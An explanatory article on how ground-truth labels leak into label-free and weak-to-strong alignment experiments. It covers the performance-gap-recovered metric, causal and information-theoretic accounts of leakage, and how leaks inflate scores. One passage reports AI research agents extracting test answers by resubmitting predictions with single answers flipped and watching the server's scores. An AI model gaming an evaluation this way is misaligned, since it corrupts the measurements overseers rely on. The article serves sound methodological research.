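# Leakage of target labels into unsupervised alignment training data

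## What label-free oversight experiments measure and what counts as a leaked label

Label leakage is an error in machine-learning experiments in which information about the correct answers reaches a method that is claimed to work without them. It matters in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, because many alignment experiments train a model with poor labels, or with none, to measure how much of its ability the model still shows. If the correct answers reach the model some other way, the score no longer measures this.

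### Why researchers hide labels they already have

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant largely through human judgement. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The two responses and the mark form a preference pair. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses, and then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce responses that score well. This depends on people being able to tell a good response from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No reviewer could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

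People who cannot judge a model's code also cannot judge whether a new way of supervising the model has worked, so nobody can study this situation directly. Researchers instead simulate it with a task whose answers they know. They hide those answers (the ground-truth labels) from the method, train the model on lower-quality supervision, and then use the answers to grade the result.

Burns and colleagues set the pattern that most later work follows. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground-truth labels and let it label a separate set of examples, mistakes included. This small model is the weak supervisor, a stand-in for the human who is out of their depth. A much more capable model, the strong student, then trains on the weak supervisor's labels. For comparison they train the same strong model on ground-truth labels, and its accuracy is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of everything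 the model could do on the task if somebody asked it properly. The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the examples right, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. A student that copied its supervisor's answers, including the errors, would stay at 60% and score 0. Each extra point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR, regardless of its source.

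One reason to expect a score above 0 is that a model that can write complicated code probably also represents whether the code works. The supervisor then only has to draw out that knowledge, not teach it. Burns and colleagues found that students usually beat their supervisors, though often by much less than the full gap.

Later experiments change who supplies the supervision. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, a 2026 paper, the weak model writes critiques instead of labels, on the theory that a weak model can often say something useful about an answer it could not have judged outright. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) remove the supervisor. Their pretrained model labels the examples itself by searching for labels that fit together, a method called internal coherence maximization. They used this method to build a reward model from 5,000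 preference pairs, without any human labels, for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, AI agents do the research. They work in sandboxes with all labels removed and send predictions to a remote server that returns a PGR. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a task where two of the paper's authors had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods.

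All these designs use ground-truth labels, which do not exist in the situation the experiments imitate. Experimenters need the labels to compute the ceiling and grade the student, and in the original design the weak supervisor also trains on some of them. Hiding the labels therefore depends on procedure, which can fail. Burns and colleagues concede in a footnote that they checked performance against ground truth many times while refining their methods. As a precaution, they kept their largest model and about half of their language tasks out of those checks.

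### Leaked relative to what

*Leakage in data mining* (2012) gives the classic definition of leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". This definition leaves open who decides what is legitimate.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, judge leakage relative to the scientific claim. They define it as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from data collection, sampling or processing and would be absent from the distribution the claim is about. In one of their examples, a study predicted hypertension using inputs that included the patient's use of anti-hypertensive drugs. Doctors don't have this record for a new patient, and wouldn't need the prediction if they did. Kapoor and Narayanan also count dependence between training and test examples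 as leakage, unless the claim concerns data with the same dependence. Their survey found reviews reporting leakage in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers in total.

Whether a label counts as leaked can depend on the claim being tested. *The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026) examines models that predict what kind of turn comes next in a conversation, such as a request or a confirmation. Giving the model the correct label of the previous turn is leakage if the claim is that the model generalises to new conversations, but admissible if the claim is about prediction within a running conversation and the system would have that label at that moment. A system has this information about its own actions, but usually has no label for what the human just did. Unlabelled text from earlier in the conversation is not label leakage under either claim, although a benchmark may forbid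 it for other reasons.

In an oversight experiment, information about the ground-truth labels has leaked if it would be unavailable in the situation the experiment stands for. A weak supervisor's noisy labels don't count as a leak, because a confused human overseer could supply something like them. Unlabelled prompts don't count either. A server that scores each attempt against the true answers does leak label information, because no such server exists for a task beyond human judgement.

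Under this definition, a leaked label need not raise the score. When Amini and colleagues deliberately showed two language models labelled neighbours, the models did better where the conversation repeated itself and worse where it changed direction, and overall accuracy changed by only −0.05 to +0.04. An unremarkable overall accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an experiment was free of leaked labels.

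Leaks also differ in how widely the leaked information applies. Item-level leakage reveals the answers to particular examples, which are of no use on any other test set. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' experiment, agents obtained such answers on a yes-or-no task by submitting their predictions twice, with a single test answer flipped the second time. The version with the higher PGR had the correct answer. The agents did this for the five test examples they were least sure of.

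Rule-level leakage reveals which features mark a preferred answer, so it also helps with examples that haven't been written yet. Wen, Ankner and colleagues generated a small dataset of poem pairs in which the "better" poem is always the one that mentions the sun, and asked a pretrained model which poem was better. No model could guess such a personal preference, and their method did no better than chance. If they had also given the model unlabelled poems for practice, and these happened to all be winners, the practice poems would not have identified the winner of any test pair. But a model that noticed they all mentioned the sun could have scored close to 100% on this test set and on a new one.

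Rule-level leakage is worse for claims about oversight because the usual remedy, a new held-out test set, does not remove it. Leaked individual answers can also lead to rule-level leakage, because a student that trains on enough of them will learn the rule behind them.

### Contamination, shortcuts and elicitation

Three other things resemble label leakage closely enough that papers mix them up with it.

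Pretraining contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the corpus on which a model originally trained. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026), which studies language models that make predictions from tables, contains a clear example. One of the evaluation tables records whether each of 753 women was in the labour force, along with details of her children and her husband's working hours. A search of the training corpus for the table's unusual column names found all 753 rows, including the labour-force labels. This is item-level leakage if the claim being tested is that the model can handle tables it has never seen. If the corpus had contained the rows without the labour-force column, it would still have been contamination, but no label would have leaked.

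Reformatted benchmarks are a harder case. Wen, Ankner and colleagues took questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and turned them into statements for the model to mark true or false. They could not inspect the training corpus of Llama, the model family they used, and they give the change of format as one of several reasons to worry less about contamination. It is a weak reason, because a model that has memorised a question and its answer can mark the matching statement true in any format. Whether this counts as leakage depends again on what the experiment is meant to show. Memorisation would undermine the conclusion that the model worked out which answers are right, but not the conclusion that it produced good labels without anyone supplying labels at this stage.

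A shortcut feature predicts the label in one dataset without being what the label is about. A regularity in the dataset is enough to create one, without any breach. For a task that tested whether programs were correct, Wen, Qiu and colleagues took sample programs from many language models so that no single model's style would reveal which programs were correct. The agents worked out how to group the programs by the model that had written them, and which groups held more correct ones. Grouping programs by style requires no labels, but identifying the groups with more correct programs does. If the agents got that information from the weak supervisor's labels, they found the shortcut by permitted means, but if they got it by watching the server's scores, it was also rule-level leakage. The PGR would be the same in both cases, and a harder test set would not reliably distinguish them, because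 on the mathematics and coding tasks, methods that exploited patterns in the data kept working on test examples from outside the training distribution.

Label-free oversight experiments are meant to elicit information from the strong model, and no amount of information from that source counts as a leak. The difficulty is showing where the information came from. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) has a good control for this. A small auditor model tries to discover a secret that experimenters trained into a larger model, and it succeeds more often when interpretability tools show it the larger model's internal states. Seeing the internal states of the base model, which never learned the secret, does not help at all, so neither the tools nor the auditor's prompt supplied the answer.

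Elicitation can become leakage when the experimenter has to complete a step that the method leaves open. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier label-free method, finds a direction inside a model that separates true statements from false ones, but it doesn't identify which end is "true". When Wen, Ankner and colleagues ran CCS as a baseline, they followed the original CCS paper and reported whichever end gave the higher accuracy. That choice takes only one bit of information from the ground-truth labels for a whole dataset, but it can turn a probe with 37% accuracy into one with 63%. This leak is avoidable. One of the methods that the agents in the automated-researcher experiment devised also uses CCS, but it picks the end that agrees more often with the weak supervisor, which an overseer without any ground truth could also do.

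### Supervision that arrives before the experiment

Burns and colleagues raise a broader worry than these cases, which they call pretraining leakage. Before the experiments, their models had been trained on a vast amount of text by competent humans. Even if that text included none of the test questions, it included examples of human-level performance, which may make such performance artificially easy to elicit, whereas there would be no such examples of knowledge beyond any human's.

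Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that unlabelled data in computer vision still carries human supervision. ImageNet, the standard photograph collection, takes its categories from a hand-built dictionary of concepts. Photographers chose each object and centred it, and other people chose which pictures to keep. The training objective adds further human judgement. For example, training a method to treat an image and its mirror image as the same thing is harmless for most objects but wrong for road signs.

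Lao also collected all 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title that appeared at CVPR, the leading vision conference, between 2020 and 2025, and had each one inspected by hand for reliance on a pretrained model from outside the paper's own contribution. That reliance rose steadily over the period, and a few model families, including DINO and CLIP, account for a large share of it. The count establishes dependence as the papers describe it, but does not measure how much the borrowed models contributed to any result. Lao deliberately singles out no paper for criticism, and proposes a short disclosure checklist covering, among other things, the source of the pretraining data, the rules used to filter it, and whether anyone tuned the pretraining on the evaluation data.

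Lao answers the objection that every learning system rests on human choices, which would make the distinction only semantic, by arguing that unavoidable assumptions are all the more worth stating. That seems right for disclosure, but the objection is stronger when applied to the word "leakage". If every trace of human judgement were a leak, every experiment with a pretrained model would have one, and the word would distinguish nothing. Defining leakage relative to what an experiment claims avoids this problem. An experiment can claim that nobody labelled the task for the model however much human text was in pretraining, but results that depend on that text can't support a claim that the method would also work where no human has ever been competent.

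Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They argue that when a model improves at a task without feedback, the supervision comes from what was already in the pretrained model. The improvement step uses no labels, but the whole pipeline, including pretraining, is semi-supervised, meaning that it learns from some labelled and many unlabelled examples.

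The central quantity is coherence, which measures how probable a whole set of answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is when the model produces them one after another, each in view of those before it:

$$\text{coherence} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_k \mid a_1, \dots, a_{k-1})$$

In their toy example, a model assigns probability 0.3 to a person having mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to a person having mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. For burgers alone, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise, at 0.35 against 0.3, but the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise on both. This result depends only on the model's initial probabilities and uses no labels. If those probabilities are wrong, choosing the most coherent answers will produce a confident wrong answer.

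Qiu and colleagues prove only that, when a model learns from some labelled and many unlabelled examples, a penalty on incoherent answers guarantees a minimum accuracy. This guarantee is best when the starting model is closest to the process that generates the true answers. They acknowledge that a better guaranteed minimum does not imply better typical performance. The most important claim for label-free methods is that coherence alone has the same effect with no labelled examples in the objective, but this is a conjecture supported by a heuristic argument. The theory also treats the earlier training data as correctly labelled samples from the same family of questions, which a web crawl approximates loosely at best.

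The paper's small experiment shows how hard it can be to track the use of labels. A one-billion-parameter Llama model's score on sets of GSM8K problems rose from 24.86% to 35.58% after 40 rounds of coherence optimization, with no answers supplied. But the model was already instruction-tuned, so its starting probabilities reflected training beyond raw text. The paper also reports an average of 45.90% across each run's best round, but identifying the best round requires the answers.

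## Theory of how unlabelled data can carry the answer

An experimenter who picks a run's best round brings label information into the result. Label information can also enter through the data, even after the label column is deleted, because the answers may have influenced which examples were collected, which model wrote them, or their order in the file.

### Which inputs are legitimate

In *Leakage in data mining*, Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and Stitelman explain leakage in terms of whether each input is legitimate, given what the model is to predict and in what circumstances. A legitimate input is one that the person using the model would really have at the time. For forecasts, this means that no input may contain information from after the moment of prediction. To enforce this, they recommend managing the data carefully and then applying a "learn-predict separation", in which labels are used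 only for learning and the finished predictor receives only legitimate inputs. They also describe ways to detect leakage for modellers who had no control over data collection, such as anyone who downloads a preference dataset.

The time rule is easy to break by accident. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which is about predicting students' results from the activity logs of a course platform, writes it out formally. Let $\mathcal{R}_i$ be all the records about student $i$, and $\tau(r)$ the time of record $r$. A prediction made at time $t$ may depend only on

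$$\mathcal{R}_i^{(\le t)} = \{\, r \in \mathcal{R}_i : \tau(r) \le t \,\}$$

and the researcher must apply this filter before any averaging or joining of tables. Suppose a researcher computes each student's average weekly logins over a whole term, and then deletes every record from after week three. The average is still in the table, and it is low for students who gave up in week five.

An oversight experiment needs the same rule, but the cutoff is whether an overseer who doesn't know the answers could have produced the data. The order of operations matters just as much. If a researcher uses ratings to choose, sort or balance responses, deleting the ratings afterwards doesn't remove their influence on the data.

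Whether a feature is legitimate also depends on the task. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) gives the example of an image's background, which is informative for telling day from night but can be spurious for other tasks. Similarly, response length in preference data is part of what the label measures if raters were asked to reward brevity, but a shortcut feature if they were asked to judge only accuracy.

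### What the standard taxonomy covers

The journal version of Kapoor and Narayanan's survey, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), revises the number of affected papers to 294 and sorts leaks into eight types. Four are failures to separate training data from test data: having no test set, preprocessing both sets together, selecting features using both sets, and leaving duplicates across them. A fifth is the use of illegitimate features. The other three concern test sets that don't represent the population a study makes claims about, because the test data are older than the training data, because training and test examples depend on each other, or because somebody chose the test cases in a biased way.

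Much of this taxonomy assumes that experimenters may use the training labels and need to protect only the test labels. In a label-free experiment the training labels are off limits too, which changes how much each type of leakage matters. A duplicate across the training and test sets does little harm if neither copy has a label. But perfectly separating the sets gives less protection than usual, because it doesn't prevent rule-level leakage.

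A biased test set can inflate accuracy without leaking labels. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of autism prediction whose accuracy was probably too high because it left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. A preference experiment that drops every pair on which raters disagreed also makes its test too easy, but this leaks labels only if the method can learn something from which pairs remain.

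Most leakage in label-free experiments falls under illegitimate features, the one type that Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide. They say that judging a feature takes domain knowledge, and ask researchers to list the features they consider suitable and justify each one. That advice is reasonable for predicting hypertension, but for preference data a more systematic way of finding how label information gets into seemingly unlabelled files helps.

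### A causal graph for preference data

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, draw one for preference pairs. The prompt $x$ and the responses $y$ and $y'$ lead to two hidden rewards, which are the values a rater privately assigns to the responses. The rewards then determine the label, in the usual model by

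$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 1 gives about 0.73. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats the same data as a kind of experiment, with the pair of responses as the treatment and the preference as the outcome, and warns that the collection of such data is often selective.

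To trace leakage, the graph also needs the model that wrote each response (the source model) and the selection of responses into the corpus. Taking one response at a time, the arrows are:

$$\text{prompt} \to \text{completion} \leftarrow \text{source model}$$
$$\text{prompt} \to \text{quality} \leftarrow \text{completion}$$
$$\text{quality} \to \text{label} \to \text{selection}$$

Quality here means how well the completion does what the prompt asks, and the label is somebody's record of it.

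A rule called d-separation shows which variables in such a graph can carry information about each other. To apply it, one traces every path between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point, and then looks at each variable in the middle of a path.

In a causal chain such as completion → quality → label, the completion carries information about the label until its quality is known. After that, its wording doesn't help predict the label. The same is true of variables that share a common cause. A source model influences both the style and the content of a completion, so style helps predict content until the source model is known.

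A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Conditioning on a collider, or on anything it influences, opens a path that was closed. For example, a completion is a collider because both the prompt and the source model influence it. If a researcher assigns prompts to models at random, the prompt alone gives no information about the model. But once someone has read a clumsy completion, learning that the prompt was easy makes a weak source model more likely.

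If every path between two variables is blocked, they are d-separated, and neither provides information about the other beyond what the fixed variables already provide. An open path usually carries information, although two influences can in principle cancel exactly.

"Fixing" a variable can mean either learning its value or keeping only the cases where it has a particular value. A corpus contains only the responses that somebody selected, so everyone who uses it has fixed the selection variable in the second sense, even if unintentionally.

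### How label information gets into unlabelled text

**Common causes.** Suppose a researcher builds each pair from one response by a large model and one by a small model, and raters prefer the large model's response in 80% of pairs. Anything that identifies the large model, such as a name in the metadata or frequent use of headings, then predicts the label with 80% accuracy. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the first response in a pair may come from a base model and the second from a model the researcher controls. If the file keeps that order, a response's position identifies the model that wrote it and so can also predict the label.

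*Breast Cancer Identification*, a report by Perlich, Melville and colleagues on winning a 2008 competition in early cancer detection, lists predictive information in the patient identifier among the most important parts of their solution. The identifier doesn't cause cancer, but a common cause would explain the link, for instance if different clinics used different ranges of numbers and saw different kinds of patients.

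The common cause can also be a person, who influences both the prompt and which answer is preferred. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics and also prefer answers full of jargon, so the prompt helps predict which answer its writer will prefer. This is not a leak, because oversight experiments normally allow the method to see prompts. It would be harder to justify attaching an annotator's identifier to supposedly unlabelled responses.

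Unlabelled text from two models is often enough to sort the responses by the model that produced them. But learning which model's responses the raters preferred takes further information, as it did with the programs that the research agents grouped by style.

Developers also train many source models on preference labels, so the completions these models write show the features that earlier raters rewarded. These completions contain rule-level information about those raters' preferences even if nobody has rated the completions themselves.

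**Selection by rating.** Suppose somebody generates a pool of responses to a prompt $x$, keeps the ones that raters liked, and publishes them without the ratings. Bayes' rule gives, for any response $c$,

$$\frac{P(c \mid x, \text{kept})}{P(c \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{kept} \mid c, x)}{P(\text{kept} \mid x)}$$

The left side is a response's frequency in the published corpus divided by its frequency in the pool, and it contains no ratings. The right side is the chance that the response passed the raters, divided by a number that is the same for every response to the prompt. A learner that knows both frequencies can therefore rank responses by their chance of a good rating without any labels. If half the responses in the pool cite a source and 60% of those in the corpus do, the ratios are 1.2 with a citation and 0.8 without, so a response with a citation was 1.5 times as likely to be kept. The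 pool's frequencies may not be hard to estimate, because a student model from the same family as the source model already assigns similar probabilities to the responses.

Selection can even create a clue that wasn't in the pool, because the selection variable becomes a collider when anything besides the rating affects it. Suppose a large model and a small model each write good responses half the time, and a curator keeps every response that is either good or from the large model. In the resulting corpus, half of the large model's responses are good and all of the small model's are, so the name of the source model now predicts quality.

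Filters of this kind can look like common sense. The LessWrong post *Three Subtle Examples of Data Leakage* describes a project to predict the prices of lots for a client who didn't care about lots above $1000. The author offered to remove the expensive lots before building any models, but withdrew the offer the next morning because the price was what the models had to predict, so nobody would know in advance which lots would sell for more than $1000.

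**Structure computed from the labels.** The Statistics.com article *controlling leaks* describes a model that classified skin moles as cancerous or benign suspiciously well. In the training images, dermatologists had placed small rulers beside the moles they thought likely to be malignant, so the model could use the ruler as a proxy for the doctor's opinion. Preference data can leak labels in a similar way if a file lists the winning response first, identifiers are assigned after sorting by score, or a prompt has more completions because annotators kept asking for another until they got a good one.

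Balanced datasets can leak labels in a less obvious way. Suppose a researcher samples many answers to each mathematics question and keeps exactly one correct and one wrong answer. A method that assumes one answer in each pair is right then relies on a fact the researcher established using the ground-truth labels. If a model marks single answers with 70% accuracy, and its scores for correct and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, picking the higher score in each pair raises accuracy to about 77%. Pairing a statement with its negation gives the same advantage without leaking labels, because logic guarantees that exactly one is true.

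*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) defines label leakage for methods that choose which features of an example to show. Such a method has no label leakage if knowing which features it chose doesn't change the probability of any label. Otherwise, the pattern of choices can encode the label even when the values of the chosen features are uninformative. The same test applies to how examples are chosen or ordered.

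A researcher can avoid structural leaks by deleting the labels first, then sorting, sampling and formatting what remains by a fixed recipe. The output then depends only on the inputs and chance, so it can't contain more information about the labels than the inputs do. This fails if the data was already filtered by rating, or if somebody chose the recipe after seeing results. In the graph, the second failure is a path from the labels through the scores and the experimenter to the method. DSSG's *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* (2020) calls the use of domain knowledge in building a model "a gray area", since it makes systems more effective but may not generalise into the future.

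### The condition in bits

The blocked-path rule has a matching condition in information theory. Lecture slides from Boston University define information leakage as initial uncertainty minus remaining uncertainty, which is the mutual information between two variables. Let $Y$ be the ground-truth labels of the evaluation examples, $A$ the auxiliary data, and $Z$ everything the experiment permits, such as the prompts and responses, the weak supervisor's labels and the pretrained model. There is no label leakage through $A$ if

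$$I(Y; A \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid A, Z) = 0$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. In words, somebody who already has everything in $Z$ gets no better at guessing the labels by also seeing $A$. If $Z$ blocks every path between $Y$ and $A$ in the graph, the condition holds.

The same notation separates the two levels of leakage. Let $\Theta$ be the rule that marks a preferred answer, treated as something the method doesn't know. The information that $A$ contains about the rule and the answers together is

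$$I(\Theta, Y; A \mid Z) = I(\Theta; A \mid Z) + I(Y; A \mid Z, \Theta)$$

The first term on the right is rule-level leakage. The second is information about particular answers that the rule doesn't determine, such as an annotator's arbitrary choice on one pair. In the poem pairs, the winner always mentions the sun, so the rule determines every answer, and all the leakage from a practice set made up of winners is in the first term.

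The number of bits leaked is a poor guide to how much a leak raises accuracy. Suppose a method is guessing on yes-or-no questions, so that each answer holds one bit. A leak that reveals a random 10% of the answers amounts to 0.1 bits per question and raises accuracy from 50% to 55%. A hint on every question that is right 55% of the time raises accuracy by the same amount, but amounts to only 0.007 bits per question. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2020) propose a measure better suited to this purpose, "maximal leakage", which is 1.1 for both leaks. It is the largest factor by which an observation can multiply someone's chance of guessing correctly, taken over everything they might want to guess about the hidden variable.

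A more serious difficulty is that the exact condition is far too lenient for mathematics and code. Somebody with unlimited time could work out every label from the inputs, for example by checking each step of a proof. $H(Y \mid Z)$ is therefore zero, and so is the mutual information, even if $A$ is the answer key. The same problem arises with the source model's name. In the graph, the author is irrelevant to quality once the full text of the prompt and completion is given, but the name may greatly help a model that can't judge the text. A practical test has to measure usable information, meaning what a learner of limited ability can extract.

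### When unlabelled inputs help honestly

It is sometimes legitimate for unlabelled data to carry information about labels. Semi-supervised learning relies on this and has been an accepted method for decades. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) argues that whether semi-supervised learning should work depends on the direction of causation between inputs and labels.

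They assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect contains no information about how the causes are distributed. For example, the basic machinery that splices genetic material may well be the same in different species, although the genomes it acts on differ. In what they call causal learning, a learner predicts an effect from its cause. More unlabelled inputs show more accurately which causes are common, but by assumption this gives no information about the mechanism, which is what the learner needs. Semi-supervised learning is therefore pointless in this case.

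In anticausal learning, the label is the cause and the input is the effect. For example, someone decides to write a 7, and that decision produces the image a program must recognise. The distribution of images and the rule for reading digits both depend on how often people write each digit and how each digit comes out on paper. Unlabelled images can therefore contain information about the rule.

Without noise, unlabelled data can be enough to recover a function completely. Suppose causes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each effect is the square of its cause. Somebody who knows how the causes are spread and that the function is increasing can work it out from the effects alone. For example, half of all effects lie below 0.25, so the cause of 0.25 must be 0.5. The causes alone don't help, because they would be spread evenly whatever the function was. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality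 and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) measures the shared information in such cases as a covariance between the density of the effects and the logarithm of the inverse function's slope. This covariance is positive for every function except the one that leaves its input unchanged.

Common assumptions of semi-supervised learning fit the anticausal direction, in which the label causes the input. One is that the boundary between two classes runs through a region with few examples, which makes sense if each class produces its own cluster of inputs. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) adds the example of co-training, which assumes that two groups of features are independent once the label is known, as would be expected if the label caused both.

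The evidence for the theory is suggestive but small. Schölkopf and colleagues sorted datasets from three earlier studies by causal direction, using their own judgement, and compared the published results. They proved no theorems and ran no new experiments. In a study of 26 classification datasets, unlabelled data gave no significant improvement on the three causal ones and helped on several where the label was a cause or shared a common cause with the inputs. In a study of 31 regression datasets, it reduced the error on all seven anticausal ones ($p = 0.0156$) but gave no significant benefit on the nine causal ones ($p = 0.6523$). The anticausal result is as strong as the two-sided version of that test can show, since 0.0156 is the smallest value it can give with seven datasets. The causal result is weaker because a test on nine datasets could easily miss a modest benefit. *From Statistical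 to Causal Learning* (2022) reports that similar results apply to natural language processing.

Unlabelled inputs can also help somewhat in the causal direction without leaking labels, because they show where examples are concentrated. A learner that can only fit a simple function does better if it fits well in those regions.

*From Dependence to Causation* (2016) extends the argument to a teacher that uses extra information to help train a student. If that information is only about the input distribution, the teacher should help only in anticausal problems. If it is about the labels, the teacher should help in both causal and anticausal problems. This suggests a rough diagnostic for oversight experiments. If auxiliary data clearly help on a causal problem, beyond what the permitted supervision and the pretrained model can explain, the data probably contained label information.

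Completions can contain information about a rater's rule even though the rater judges them only after they are written. If completions were sampled without regard to quality, preference labelling would be a causal problem and the text should contain nothing about the rule, but real preference data seldom meet that condition. Human authors try to write what readers will like, so human taste influences both the text and the ratings. If a researcher tells a model to write a deliberately wrong answer, the label comes first and causes the text. Source models and selection by rating add further links between text and labels. Schölkopf and colleagues group datasets that have an unobserved common cause with anticausal ones, because in both cases the inputs can contain information about the rule.

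A gain from unlabelled data is evidence of leakage only if the data would not carry the same information about the answers in the situation the experiment is meant to represent. If a model's working programs naturally look different from its broken ones, an overseer who can't read the programs could still collect thousands of them and find the two clusters. A method that uses this difference is working as intended. But if the broken programs look different because someone asked for broken programs, or because the working ones passed a filter that used the answers, the overseer would have no such clusters to find.

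### How much a leak inflates the PGR

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 66% and the strong ceiling 80%, so the true PGR is 6/20, or 0.30. Now let a leak settle a random 10% of the test items, meaning that any model with access to the leak gets those items right. A model with accuracy $a$ would have got some of them right anyway. It gains only on the ones it would have missed, so its accuracy becomes $a + 0.1(1-a)$. For the student this is 69.4%. What happens to the PGR depends on who else has the leak:

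| Who has the leak | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 66% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Student only | 60% | 69.4% | 80% | 0.47 |
| Student and ceiling | 60% | 69.4% | 82% | 0.43 |
| All three | 64% | 69.4% | 82% | 0.30 |
| All three, but the weak supervisor absorbs only half | 62% | 69.4% | 82% | 0.37 |
| Weak supervisor only | 64% | 66% | 80% | 0.13 |

The PGR returns to 0.30 when all three models share the leak equally, and this is no accident of the numbers. Write $\lambda$ for the share of items that the leak settles. Each accuracy $a$ becomes $\lambda + (1-\lambda)a$, so the difference between any two accuracies $a$ and $b$ becomes

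$$\big[\lambda + (1-\lambda)a\big] - \big[\lambda + (1-\lambda)b\big] = (1-\lambda)(a-b)$$

The PGR is one difference in accuracy divided by another. A leak shrinks both differences by the same factor, which cancels unless the whole test set leaks. The accuracies are still too high, so a claim that the student reaches 69% would be wrong even though the PGR is right.

The proof needs all three models to absorb the leak equally. Let the weak supervisor, student and ceiling have accuracies $w$, $s$ and $c$ and absorb shares $\lambda_w$, $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_c$. Then

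$$\text{PGR}' = \frac{(s-w) + \lambda_s(1-s) - \lambda_w(1-w)}{(c-w) + \lambda_c(1-c) - \lambda_w(1-w)}$$

Larger models may well absorb more of the leak, for instance because they memorize more of their pretraining text. The student and the ceiling are the same large model trained in different ways, so the likely error is the one in the fifth row of the table, where the PGR rises to 0.37 even though every model had access to the leak.

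The leaked items must also be a random sample. Suppose instead that the leaked 10% are all items that the ceiling model gets right and the other two models get wrong. The weak supervisor's accuracy then rises to 70% and the student's to 76%, while the ceiling's stays at 80%. The PGR doubles to 0.60, even though the same labels leaked to all three models.

Rule-level leakage breaks the invariance in another way. The ceiling model has trained on ground-truth labels, and in the original weak-to-strong design so has the weak supervisor. Both may already have learned the rule from those labels, so a leak that reveals it adds little to their accuracy but a good deal to the student's. Training all three models on the same contaminated data then gives a result close to the "student only" row.

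A given leak inflates the measured PGR more when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is smaller. If only the student has the leak, the measured PGR rises by $\lambda(1-s)/(c-w)$. If the weak supervisor's accuracy is raised to 75% and the student's to 76.5%, the true PGR is still 0.30, but the same 10% leak now raises the measured PGR to 0.77. Experiments with a small gap therefore need much cleaner data to support the same claim.

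A leak can also produce a positive PGR when the student has gained nothing over its supervisor. A student that merely copies a supervisor with 60% accuracy should have a PGR of 0. If a leak gives this student alone the answers to 15% of the test items, its accuracy rises to 66% and its PGR to 0.30, the same as that of the leak-free student in the first row. When only the student had the leak and the leaked fraction $\lambda$ is known, the true accuracy is $(s' - \lambda)/(1-\lambda)$, where $s'$ is the reported accuracy. For a reported 66% and a 15% leak, this gives 60%, the same as the supervisor's accuracy.

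## Leaks reported in weak-to-strong training experiments

A published PGR of 0.30 could therefore be a real gain, a leak or a mixture of the two. Burns and colleagues reported a result of about this size in the original weak-to-strong experiments and openly discussed how label information might have contributed to it. They used 22 public language datasets, chess puzzles, and the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students trained only on a weak supervisor's labels did worst on the ChatGPT comparisons, where they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Adding two steps raised this to about 30–40%, comparable to the other tasks. Burns and colleagues call one of these steps cheating, while the other, generative finetuning, is harder to judge.

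### Training on the completions without the preferences

Generative finetuning gives the student an extra round of ordinary language-model training, predicting the next word of relevant text, before it gets any weak labels. This is meant to help the student represent the task clearly, which should make the weak labels work better. Earlier work found that a language model trained on online reviews, without their ratings, learns to represent whether a review is positive.

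Developers normally start a reward model from a model finetuned on demonstrations of good behaviour. Burns and colleagues instead reused the comparison data, in which each conversation has at least two candidate completions. They trained the student on every conversation with each of its completions, ignoring which ones the raters preferred.

They argue that this shouldn't in principle leak the preferences, because the text includes the completions that raters ranked worst. The argument is right as far as it goes. Training on only the winning completions would show the student what raters like, but when the file includes every completion, the ratings don't affect its contents.

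Information about the target labels can still leak through the model that wrote the completions. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that humans or stronger models may have written some of them, and compare the possible leakage to pretraining leakage. If a capable assistant wrote most of the dataset, the typical completion is good, and a student model can learn its features from the text alone. The weak labels are then needed only to show the student that typical completions are better than unusual ones.

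Whether this counts as a leak depends on what data an overseer would have. Someone supervising the most capable model in existence could legitimately train on as much of that model's output as they want, good and bad, but would have nothing written by a stronger model. The largest student in the paper's headline reward-modelling result was only about as capable as GPT-3.5, so stronger models did exist. Burns and colleagues suggest collecting completions only from weaker models, which would prevent such a leak, but leave that for future work.

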